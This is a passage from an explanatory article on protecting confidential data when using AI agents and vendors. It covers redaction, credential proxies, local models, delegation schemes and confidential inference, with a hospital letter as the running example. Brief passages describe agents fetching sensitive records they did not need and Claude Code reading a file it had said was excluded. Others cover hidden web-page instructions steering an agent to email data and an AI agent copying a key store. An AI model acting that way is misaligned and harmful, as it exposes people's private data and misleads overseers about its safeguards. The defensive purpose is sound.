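3. The agent program opens the file on the programmer's computer. The password has not left the hospital yet.
4. The program adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends a second request. Now the vendor has the password, and so does any router on the way.
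5. The model finds a misspelt server name and asks to correct it. The program makes the change and sends a third request, which contains the password again.
6. The agent reports that it has corrected the server name. The programmer reads that sentence and may never learn what else was in the file.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. If a task takes 40 requests and the agent reads a password after the first, the other 39 contain that password. Thieves who copy traffic only for short periods, as in the largest breach Dragos found, can therefore capture a password that the agent read an hour earlier.

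Codex resends the conversation history partly so that it works for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a privacy measure. OpenAI's interface lets a program refer to an earlier response instead, but then OpenAI has to store the conversation.

### Changed values can break the work

A leftover label in a letter is easy to correct, but in a command it can stop the agent's work. Suppose the client has replaced "Keller" with "[PERSON_1]" and the model tries to open the folder "letters/[PERSON_1]". The command fails because no such folder exists. Many agents also edit a file by specifying the old text and the new text, and the edit fails if the old text contains a label that isn't in the file. An edit that succeeds can do more harm, because it may write a made-up replacement name, such as "Anna Berg", into the payroll records.

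The client therefore has to restore the original values before a tool runs, and replace them again in the tool's output before the next request. It should also use the same substitute for each value at every step. Bolin explains that the vendor can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so changing the substitutes at each step would make a long task slower and more expensive.

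Restoring names is safe for a file on the hospital's own computer, but not for every tool. If the model searches the web for "[PERSON_1] sick leave", restoring the label sends Dr. Keller's name to the search engine. Arcjet's *How to redact sensitive data before sending it to OpenAI or Anthropic* advises checking what the model has written into a tool call before the tool runs. (Arcjet sells security software for AI applications.)

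Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a more selective design. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. The model receives only labels such as [EMAIL_1], and the client looks up the real address when it passes the data to the database. The client can also enforce fixed rules about which data may go where. Without such rules, hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent email [EMAIL_1] to a stranger, and the client would fill in the real address.

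### Editor, agent program or gateway?

A customer can put a filter in three places.

| Place | What the filter can control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Typed text and files that an administrator has excluded | Tool results, and files the agent opens in some other way |
| Agent program | Individual file reads, commands and tool results | Tools that run outside its restrictions |
| Company gateway | The whole request to the vendor, including tool results | Requests that bypass it, and data that tools send elsewhere |

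GitHub's coding assistant Copilot lets administrators list files that it must not use. In August 2026, GitHub still said these exclusions did not work in the agent modes of Visual Studio Code and other editors. In September, GitHub extended them to Copilot's app and command-line tool (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). Even where the exclusions work, the editor may indirectly pass some information from an excluded file to Copilot.

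Users can easily be wrong about which exclusions work. The Register put sample secrets in a .env file, listed that file in .claudeignore, and asked Anthropic's agent Claude Code to read the .env file. Claude Code read it, although Claude had described .claudeignore as a working safeguard. The test used an early 2.1 version, and Anthropic has released many more versions since. Written instructions to the agent aren't reliable either. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the line "do not read secrets" in the agent's instruction file "a preference, not enforcement".

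The agent program is the best place to control individual actions, because it can identify which file or tool each passage comes from. But its restrictions may cover less than users would expect from their names. Claude Code has a sandbox that uses the operating system to limit what a program can reach. Anthropic explains that it covers only shell commands, the text commands that the agent runs on the computer. Blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it, so that tool needs its own rule. Local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to tools, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and even when on, it lets commands read credential files unless someone has blocked those files.

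A company gateway forwards an organisation's requests to the vendor. Claude Code can send its model requests to a gateway in readable form, according to Anthropic, so the gateway can filter typed text, files and tool results together. It can't filter what a tool on the employee's computer sends directly to a search engine, or what an employee types into a private account. An ordinary web proxy can't replace the gateway, because the traffic passes through it encrypted.

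Some companies also scan their stored code for passwords. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these scans miss secrets in output that nobody saves.

### Passwords the model never sees

All of these filters can miss a password, as redaction did in the LLM-Redactor tests. But a model never needs to know a password. It only needs the command to work, so the agent can use a reference while separate software inserts the secret. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes such a system for agents that run in its sandboxes:

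1. The user stores the real key in the computer's password store, outside the sandbox.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".
3. The agent sends a request to a web service with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the destination is approved, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.
5. The service answers, and the agent receives the result.

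If the vendor leaks this conversation, the thief gets a useless placeholder instead of the real key. The key can still get back to the agent if the service repeats it in an error message. Docker's proxy masks the common forms of some keys in responses, but Docker says it can't guarantee that it will catch every one, for example if a service splits the key across two fields.

This design wouldn't work for the payroll password, because most database programs don't use the proxy. Anthropic suggests a custom tool for such cases. With this tool, the agent sends its question to a small service outside the sandbox. The service holds the password, queries the database and returns the answer.

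Hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. An agent given a placeholder for the payroll system's key can still fetch every salary in the hospital, and those salaries then go to the vendor. The hospital should also limit what each key can access.

Many tools still rely on an ordinary key stored in a file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials. It also found that 53% used fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that can issue short-lived tokens. A separate survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid.

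If a key leaks anyway, the hospital can cancel it. A key that expires after an hour stops working even if the hospital never notices the leak, but an hour may be too long. McDaniel describes an AI agent that went from scanning public code to copying data out of a Microsoft key store in about five minutes.

The hospital can't cancel Dr. Keller's diagnosis as it could a key, and separate software can't insert the diagnosis afterwards if the model needs it to answer. The hospital can therefore withhold every password from the model without making the answer worse, but it has to decide for each task which medical facts to share.

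### How often agents take too much

If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor receives a record as soon as the agent adds it to the prompt, even if the agent's final output never mentions it. *AgentDAM* (2025), an early test with simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, found that agents sometimes use sensitive information they don't need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the earlier stage, when the agent fetches the data.

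Researchers gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with synthetic records, after defining the minimum data each task required. In one task, the user asked for a scholarship report by its exact file name. A spreadsheet with nearly the same name included details of a student's psychiatric treatment that were not in the report.

The agents fetched sensitive data they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases, with the small model Llama-3.2-3B lowest and Claude Sonnet 4 highest. Agents that completed more tasks generally did this more often. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with a rate of 21%, so an agent can be useful without fetching as much unneeded data.

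*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose the least intrusive source. To book a taxi from the airport, for example, an agent needed to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight page or open the user's private travel account, which also held passport details. All three gave the same answer. Across 55 such tasks, five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45%. The most careful model, gpt-oss-120b, went from 10% to 42% because it had mostly been asking the user. This suggests that agents working overnight, when users can't answer questions, are more likely to open confidential sources.

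In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) studied what agents pass to outside tools. They gave three older models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near the user's cancer doctor. A weather service needs only the city, but an agent may send the name and address of the cancer centre.

The three experiments also tested instructions to protect privacy.

| Experiment | Model | Unneeded data without an instruction | With an instruction |
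|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, data fetched | GPT-5.1 | 21% of cases | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, data fetched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% of cases | 36% |
| Biéchy and colleagues, confidential source opened | Average of five | 30% of runs | 29% |
| Li and Xu, data sent to tools | GPT-4o | 82% of calls | 36% |
| Li and Xu, data sent to tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% of calls | 50% |
| Li and Xu, data sent to tools | Llama-3.3-70B | 81% of calls | 76% |

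The least effective instruction stated a single general principle, while Li and Xu's included concrete examples. Specific instructions may therefore work better, though the models and tasks also differed. Labels helped more than the general principle. When Biéchy and colleagues labeled each source as minimally, slightly or extremely intrusive, the rate fell from 30% to 23%, and adding the instruction lowered it to 15%. None of the experiments included the strongest current models.

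Li and Xu also built a filter that rewrites tool calls before they leave. It gives each call a privacy cost:

PC = Σ S(p) · E · N(p)

- p is a sensitive detail in the call, and Σ adds up the costs of all of them.
- S(p) is how sensitive the detail is, from 1 to 4.
- E is how exposed it will be, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company without a data-protection contract.
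- N(p) is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does.

In the weather example, the cancer centre's name scores 4, and its street and postcode score 3 each, so the total score is 10. After the filter shortens the location to "New York, NY", the total score is 0. On 307 calls from the three models, the filter reduced the total score by 81% to 92%. But the formula counts only details the software detects, and the basic version found just 43% of direct identifiers.

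This filter wouldn't protect the user from the vendor, because the vendor's model has already read about the cancer doctor by the time it writes the tool call. *Minim* (2026) instead runs locally and trims a web page before the agent reads it, scoring each part for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it.

### Fetching less

The scoring is difficult because requests in ordinary language seldom specify which data they require. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the agent may not know at the start what it will need. For routine work, the hospital can do without a detector by deciding in advance which data the agent needs and giving it access only to that data.

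The hospital can copy only the files needed for the task into a separate folder and run the whole agent program in a container, an isolated environment that can't reach the rest of the computer. Read-only access isn't enough, because the agent can still disclose files it can't change. Anthropic therefore recommends removing credential files from the folder first.

With databases, the hospital can return individual fields instead of whole records. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent needed two blood values. It could request "glucose, hba1c" and receive only those, or request "\*" and receive the complete patient record, including the national identity number and home address. For the Norhaven letter, the two fields would be the start date of the leave and the monthly salary.

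The agents in that experiment could choose the broad request. The hospital could remove that choice by building a tool that accepts a staff number and returns only those two fields. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a workflow set such limits with a privacy reviewer, instead of leaving them to the agent. They didn't measure the effect of these limits, but the vendor can't receive a diagnosis through a tool that returns only those two fields.

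The agent can also write a short program that processes the data on the customer's side and returns only the result. In Anthropic's example, the program searches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows for pending orders and shows the model five of them. The same method could calculate Dr. Keller's sick pay without the model seeing her salary. It also reduces costs because the vendor charges for the text it processes. However, the customer needs a secure place to run code that a model wrote. If the program prints whole rows while the agent is looking for an error, those rows still go to the vendor.

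Field limits work only if the database keeps sensitive facts in separate fields. If someone types "breast cancer, back in June" into the remarks, an agent that needs the remarks will also fetch the diagnosis, and the hospital will again need a detector to catch it.

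## When can a local model do the work?

A local model can process a messy remarks field without a detector, because the text never leaves the hospital. Whether this is practical depends on the hospital's hardware and how hard the task is.

### Memory and speed

The hospital needs an open-weight model, since it can't download the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The machine's memory has to hold all the parameters:

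memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB of memory, more than any gaming graphics card has. Quantization reduces the memory needed by rounding the parameters to fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If a block's scale is 0.05, the software stores the parameter 0.2371 as the whole number 5 and later reads it as 0.25. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually a little at 4 bits and much more below that.

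At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the 30 billion parameters need 15 GB. Real files are larger because they include the scales and keep some parts at higher precision. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) used a 5.6 GB 4-bit file for a model with 9 billion parameters, or about 5 bits per parameter. At that rate, the larger model needs about 19 GB.

The model also needs memory for the intermediate results it keeps for each token of the prompt and answer. A model with 48 layers that stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 0.1 MB per token, or 3 GB for a personnel file of 30,000 tokens.

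| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone or ordinary laptop |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |
| 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | A server with many data-centre cards |

A local model's speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory, because the machine has to read the model's weights again for every token. A top gaming card reads about 1,800 GB per second, so with 15 GB of weights it can write at most 120 tokens per second. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second can write about 7. A 400-token letter would take three seconds on the card and a minute on the laptop.

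Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 30-billion-parameter model used only 3 billion per token, the laptop could generate up to 67 tokens per second. The model would still need the full 15 GB of memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

### Whose machine is it?

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, the prompt stays on the device, but only a small model fits. A company server can run a larger model for all staff. The prompt then crosses the company's network, and IT administrators may be able to read it, but no outside company does.

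Running the model on a rented cloud machine means relying on a vendor again. The hospital can choose the model and switch off logging, but the cloud company controls the computer and could in principle read its memory, unless the hardware prevents this. A court can also send the cloud company an order.

Customers sometimes call an open-weight model "private" even when another company runs it. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is free to download, but Amazon also runs it on its Bedrock service with zero data retention, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch* (2026). A hospital that uses Ergo through Bedrock sends its prompts to Amazon and relies on a contract, as with any other vendor.

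### How far behind are open models?

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026).

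Newer results vary greatly by task. Amazon (2026) published these scores with Ergo. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are open models, and the last two are closed.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
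| Amazon's private tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Open models have caught up on the first two tests but are far behind on the last two. The private tasks are the best evidence of a remaining gap, because developers can tune a model to a public test, whereas Amazon kept these tasks out of training. Ergo trails by 15 to 20 points on them, even though they come from Amazon's own businesses and should favour Ergo if they favour any model. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Fable models, so the full gap is probably larger.

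Very few customers can run these open models on a desktop computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its 4-bit download is 626 GB, which needs twenty 32 GB gaming graphics cards to hold it. Tunguz, an investor, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Ergo also can't read images, so the hospital would need other software for scanned letters.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, since developers often tune small models to particular tests. If the estimate still holds, one card in December 2026 can run models roughly as capable as the best that leading vendors offered between December 2025 and June 2026.

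A routine letter needs much less than that. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model small enough for a laptop, on 600 real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They include job applications, business documents and emails, much like a personnel officer's work. GPT-4o rated Gemma's answer at least as good as its own in 88% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was judging its own answers, so this doesn't show how Gemma compares with today's best models. It does suggest that a model on an ordinary laptop could write the sick-pay letter.

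### What does a local machine cost?

A local machine rarely saves a small organisation money. The Norhaven hospital might buy a gaming card for $2,500, the upper limit Epoch AI gave for an RTX 5090 in August 2025. If the rest of the computer costs $1,500, the machine lasts three years, and an administrator spends two hours a month on it at $50 an hour, the total is $7,600. Electricity adds about 0.025 cents per letter if the card draws 600 watts for five seconds and power costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

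Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. A letter with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output therefore costs 0.25 cents. The local machine breaks even after

$7,600 / ($0.0025 − $0.00025) ≈ 3.4 million letters,

or about 3,100 a day for three years. If the vendor's model cost ten times as much, the figure would fall to about 280 a day. At 50 confidential letters a day, the local machine costs about 14 cents a letter. The hospital would be paying for privacy, and also accepting a weaker model than Ergo.

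Self-hosting Ergo costs more than using the hosted version, but some businesses accept this to keep their data in-house, according to *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026). It is also unclear how easy self-hosting will be, because Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

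### Keeping only the sensitive requests

The simplest way to combine a small local model with a stronger remote one is routing, where software on the customer's side keeps sensitive requests on the local model and sends the rest to the vendor. For example, the Norhaven letter stays in the hospital, while a question about spreadsheet formulas goes to the vendor.

Routing depends on recognising sensitive requests, so it has the same recall problem as redaction, but a missed request exposes the whole prompt. The choice of route can also leak information. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) cites research in which someone watching encrypted traffic could tell which model had answered. If the hospital's requests to the vendor stop mid-conversation, an observer may guess that the subject has become confidential. A system called AVEC limits this leak by making some routing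 decisions at random. A hospital should randomise only by keeping some harmless requests local, because sending confidential ones to the vendor at random would expose them.

### A stripped question for a stronger model

Delegation lets the vendor's model help with a sensitive request without receiving it. For the Norhaven letter, the local model might request "a template for a letter to an employee about sick pay" from the vendor's model, then add Dr. Keller's name, dates and salary.

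Later work usually starts from the system in *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024). A local model reads the request and writes a new prompt without the private details. The remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original request. The test used 237 real ChatGPT requests that contained personal details, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the remote one. A judge model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original answer.

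| Method | Answer at least as good as the original | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |

PAPILLON clearly did better than redaction. It beat the local model alone by only four points, or nine or ten of 237 requests, and it sent some personal details to do so. These scores are also approximate, because people agreed with the judge's verdicts only 65% to 71% of the time.

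The local model has to be good enough to write the question that goes to the remote model. With a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, PAPILLON kept quality in 58% of cases and sent 39% of the personal details. Even the best version sometimes wrote a question that didn't match the user's request. When one user wanted an email rewritten, it wrote a question about cheap means of transport.

Ryu and colleagues retested PAPILLON and other systems on the 600 requests described above. Their system, P2Skill, splits a request into parts, sends the harmless parts to the vendor, rewrites or withholds the rest, and merges the results. PRISM routes requests by sensitivity and adds noise to the text. All the systems in this table except Presidio used Gemma 4 E2B as the local model.

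| Method | Identifiers sent | Answer at least as good as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 0% | 88% |
| PAPILLON | 79% | 87% |
| P2Skill | 16% | 69% |
| Presidio | 46% | 53% |
| PRISM | 29% | 29% |

The local model alone beat every mixed system on both measures. A small model can lose information each time it splits, rewrites or merges text, and a vague question tends to get a vague answer. PAPILLON's leakage also depended heavily on the local model. With Llama 3.2, leakage fell to 26%, but quality also fell, to 24%.

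This result doesn't rule out delegation, because Ryu and colleagues did not select requests that were too hard for the local model. A remote model can add little to a letter that the local model already writes well. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models a customer would use now.

The remote model does help on harder questions. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) used medical exam questions with irrelevant private details mixed in. Llama 3.1 alone answered 60.7% correctly, and GPT-4o with the full question answered 79.5%. PAPILLON scored 49.2%, worse than its own local model, and sent at least one unneeded private detail in 47% of questions. The paper's own rewriter scored 66.7% and sent unneeded private details in 4% of questions.

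They trained that rewriter, a model with 3 billion parameters, by giving each rewritten question a score:

R = −1 if it contains an unneeded private detail; otherwise R = ρ^α · L

- ρ is the share of the necessary details that the new question keeps.
- α is a number between 0 and 1, which makes the first few necessary details count most.
- L is 1 for a short question and falls towards 0 if the question is too long.

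Both halves of the rule are necessary. Without the penalty, the share of everyday requests that leaked an unneeded detail rose from 8% to 50%. Without the reward for necessary details, the rewriter kept only 30% of them in the medical questions, down from 71%.

The low leak rates count only details that the researchers had marked in advance. When a judge model checked for any privacy problem, it flagged at least one in 68% of the rewritten questions, most often a combination of clues that could identify someone. The rewriter also made up private details in 6.6% of cases, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who suddenly turned pale.

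*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) tried to deal with such combinations by adjusting PAPILLON's instructions to increase the estimated number of people who fit the description. That number hardly changed. Answers improved with most local models, but leakage of direct identifiers rose with four of the six, for example from 25% to 36% with Llama 3.1. The goal did not include protecting those identifiers. *Privacy-R1* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a local model to choose which text to send.

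In another design, the local and remote models write the answer together, word by word, and only the local model sees the private records. On one medical test, *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports a score of 66.4 for the pair, compared with 50.1 for the local model and 38.7 for the remote one. But if the remote model receives each chosen word so that it can continue the answer, the vendor can read any private facts that appear there.

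The other design suits calculations. *ReCast* (2026) describes a method that changes the topic and the numbers in a problem, asks the remote model for a program that solves it, and runs the program locally with the real numbers. This would give the exact sick pay without showing the vendor the salary, as would an agent's program that runs on the hospital's side.

### Who guards the local server?

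A hospital that runs its own model also takes over the vendor's security work. The most common mistake is to leave the server open to the internet. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for local models, and 1,652 of them (31%) answered without a password (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*). The Hacker News (2026) republished the study in May.

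The team found the servers by searching public records of web certificates for addresses that began with words such as "ai" or "llm". The 31% therefore applies to servers with such addresses, not to all Ollama servers, and certainly not to those that are unreachable from outside. Marr cites Cisco's 18% figure from September 2025 as evidence that the problem is growing, but a difference in sampling could also explain the rise.

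Counts of reachable servers vary even more. LeakIX counted 12,000 (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 on a single day in July 2026, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 over repeated scans, which also pick up machines that are online only briefly.

An open Ollama server doesn't automatically reveal old prompts, because Ollama doesn't store them. Strangers can still use the model at the owner's expense, and some of the servers Marr found were apparently handling medical data. Default settings seem to matter a great deal. Of more than 12,000 reachable copies of Open WebUI, another program for local models, only 24 lacked a login.

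Prompts can also remain on a well-protected machine. Ibrahim and colleagues put unique codes into prompts and then searched for them. LM Studio, a desktop program for local models, had written the prompts to an unencrypted log, where they were still present days later. After the researchers switched off the setting "logSensitiveData" and restarted the program, they found no new copies. They found none of the codes in Ollama's files.

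The server's memory was harder to clean. After 12 people used one server in turn, the researchers recovered prompts from 11 of them. Modified software cut the amount of recovered text by 69% but still left 11 people exposed. Any program running under the same user account, including a malicious browser extension or other add-on, might be able to read that memory. After stopping the server, the researchers found no copies of the prompts in the memory it had used.

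Sharing a server among staff can also expose one user's conversations to another. In llama.cpp, the engine inside many local programs, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a user with a valid password could load another user's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. The flaw affects only servers with conversation saving switched on. A hospital could leave saving off, or run separate servers for the personnel office and the wards.

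The model file can be dangerous too. Files in some older formats can run hidden code as soon as a program opens them. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, is meant to contain only data, but a bug in the software that reads it could still let an attacker in. Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests with damaged files, and none crashed the program or loaded. This is reassuring, but it covers only one version of one program. LeakIX warns that if Ollama runs with full administrator rights, a single file-writing bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The hospital should give the program as few rights as possible and check each download against the developer's published checksum. A matching checksum proves that nobody has swapped the file, but not that the developer's model is harmless.

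Finally, an application that looks local may send prompts to a remote model. Marr's team found 518 models on the Ollama servers that were only front ends for remote models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee who picked one of those from the menu would send the prompt to a vendor. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Ollama itself made no outside connections in 205 test sessions with local models. The hospital can run a similar test by blocking the machine's outgoing connections and checking that the model still answers. If nobody needs the machine to reach the internet, the block can stay in place.

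## How does confidential computing hide a prompt from the vendor?

A local model keeps the prompt in the hospital, but the strongest closed models run only on servers that their vendors own or rent. With confidential inference, the officer could send such a model the whole Norhaven prompt, including the diagnosis, and only the software inside the vendor's trusted execution environment (TEE) could read it.

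### The path of one request

Services differ in the details, but a typical request goes like this:

1. The vendor starts a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, inside the TEE. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that stays in the chip. It also switches off debugging functions that would let an operator watch the program.
2. As the software loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character.
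3. The software in the TEE generates a pair of keys. It gives out the public key and keeps the private one.
4. The officer's client sends a random number. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint, the public key and the random number. This document is the attestation.
5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If anything is wrong, it sends no prompt.
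6. The client and the TEE agree on a secret key, and the client encrypts the prompt with it.
7. Routers and the vendor's other servers pass on the encrypted prompt. The TEE decrypts it, runs the model, and returns the letter in encrypted form.

In step 2, the hardware combines the fingerprints of all the components:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values before hashing them. The hardware repeats this for the startup program, the operating system and the software that runs the model. If the vendor added a logging program at any stage, the final value would be different, and loading something else afterwards wouldn't restore the expected value.

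For step 6, the client can pick a secret number a and send gᵃ, while the TEE picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ, where g is a public number. Both sides can then compute gᵃᵇ. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which someone who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ can't feasibly compute it. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built such an exchange with a TEE on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. The two sides agree on a temporary secret and protect each message against replay.

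The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an attestation made before someone tampered with the machine. The signed document must also include the public key, because otherwise the vendor could show the client a genuine attestation from a clean TEE and have the client encrypt the prompt with a key the vendor holds.

The client's encryption ends inside the TEE, not at the router, so the router can read only what the encryption doesn't cover, such as the account name, the time and the size of the request. The encryption also doesn't cover what the model sends out of the TEE, such as a web search for Dr. Keller's name.

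### Protecting the graphics card

A large model does most of its calculations on graphics cards or similar chips, which are separate from the main processor. The prompt has to pass from the processor to these chips, so a TEE that covered only the processor would leave the prompt readable on the chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to protect the prompt on the card. The first is to use a card with its own TEE, such as the H100. The processor's TEE decrypts the prompt, re-encrypts it for the card, and sends it. The card decrypts it in its private memory and turns off features that could reveal the data, such as memory dumps and performance counters. In a stricter version, only the card has the key, and the processor passes along data it can't read. The second way, for cards without a TEE, is to extend the processor's TEE to include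 the card.

Chip makers and cloud companies now sell parts of this protection. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes TDX Connect, a secure channel between the processor's TEE and accelerators from any manufacturer. Google Cloud rents machines that supply signed attestations for both the processor and the graphics card. The client should check both, because a genuine processor could send the prompt to an unprotected card.

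The largest models need many graphics cards, so prompts also travel between cards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections out of their paper. Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its fast links to other cards, but the newer Blackwell generation does.

### How can an outsider check the code?

Since an attestation proves only which program is running, somebody has to read the code to find out whether it deletes prompts. The vendor can publish its source code, but the TEE runs a compiled version. Compiling the same source twice often gives files with different hashes, for example because each file stores the date it was compiled.

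Reproducible builds solve this problem. The vendor holds constant everything that could vary, such as the compiler version, the order of files and the dates, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. If the fingerprint of an auditor's build matches the attested one, the TEE is running the code the auditor read. A vendor that wants to keep its source secret can publish the compiled program instead, but that is much harder for auditors to read.

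The vendor might still publish a harmless version for auditors and run another for a single customer. A public log of released versions makes this difficult. The client accepts only software in the log, so the vendor would have to list the special version where anyone could find it. Each state of the log contains a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so the vendor can't later remove one without detection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) adds that logs can keep old attestations, which lets an auditor check what was running on a past date.

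A log makes bad code discoverable, but someone still has to look for it. According to Miller, volunteers do most of this checking for the smaller providers.

### What the client still has to trust

The system depends on the chip maker's signing keys. Anyone who stole one could sign an attestation for an ordinary computer, and the client would send that computer the prompt. The hospital must also assume that the chip isolates memory even from someone who can open the server, and researchers have broken that isolation on some chips.

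The client also relies on the published code. An honest vendor may overlook a bug that lets an intruder in, and the attestation will still be valid.

The third weak point is the program that does the checking, which often comes from the vendor. If the officer uses a web page, the vendor's server delivers the checking code on every visit. It could send only her a version that skips the check and still shows a padlock. An open-source client that the hospital installs itself would be safer.

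Some systems with "confidential" in their name don't protect the prompt from the vendor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model owner from the cloud company that owns the servers, and they treat the customer's ability to check the model owner's software as optional. Without that check, the TEE can keep the cloud company from reading the prompt, but the customer must trust the model owner. A TEE can also protect the model instead of the prompt, for instance when a developer installs its secret model on a customer's machines. The hospital should therefore ask whom the system hides the data from.

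If all these assumptions hold, confidential inference protects against a legal order better than a deletion promise does. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a company can't hand over queries it can't read. A court might order a vendor to change its software to record future prompts. But the new version would have a different fingerprint, and clients would reject it unless the vendor also added it to the approved list.

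### Apple, Meta and Google

Apple, Meta and Google already run such systems, mainly for functions in their own consumer products.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips, with the same security technology as its phones. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list it in a tamper-evident log. Researchers can therefore examine the software Apple runs, and a user's device automatically limits the data it sends to servers that attest to running software listed in the log.

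Apple also tries to stop anyone from routing a particular person's requests to a particular server, so that an intruder who controlled one server would get a random selection of requests rather than Dr. Keller's. In *PCC* (2024), Trail of Bits praises this idea but warns that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee. Apple makes the chips, the servers and the devices that check them, so a user who doubts Apple has no other company's signature to rely on.

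Meta's Private Processing does the same for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on companies' system designs, the phone and the TEE share a short-lived key that the relay between them doesn't have. The TEE doesn't write the messages to disk or keep them after the session. If Meta modifies the software, the system should either stop working or leave a trace in a public log. At launch, Meta promised researchers the compiled software image, the source code of the most important parts and a detailed design paper.

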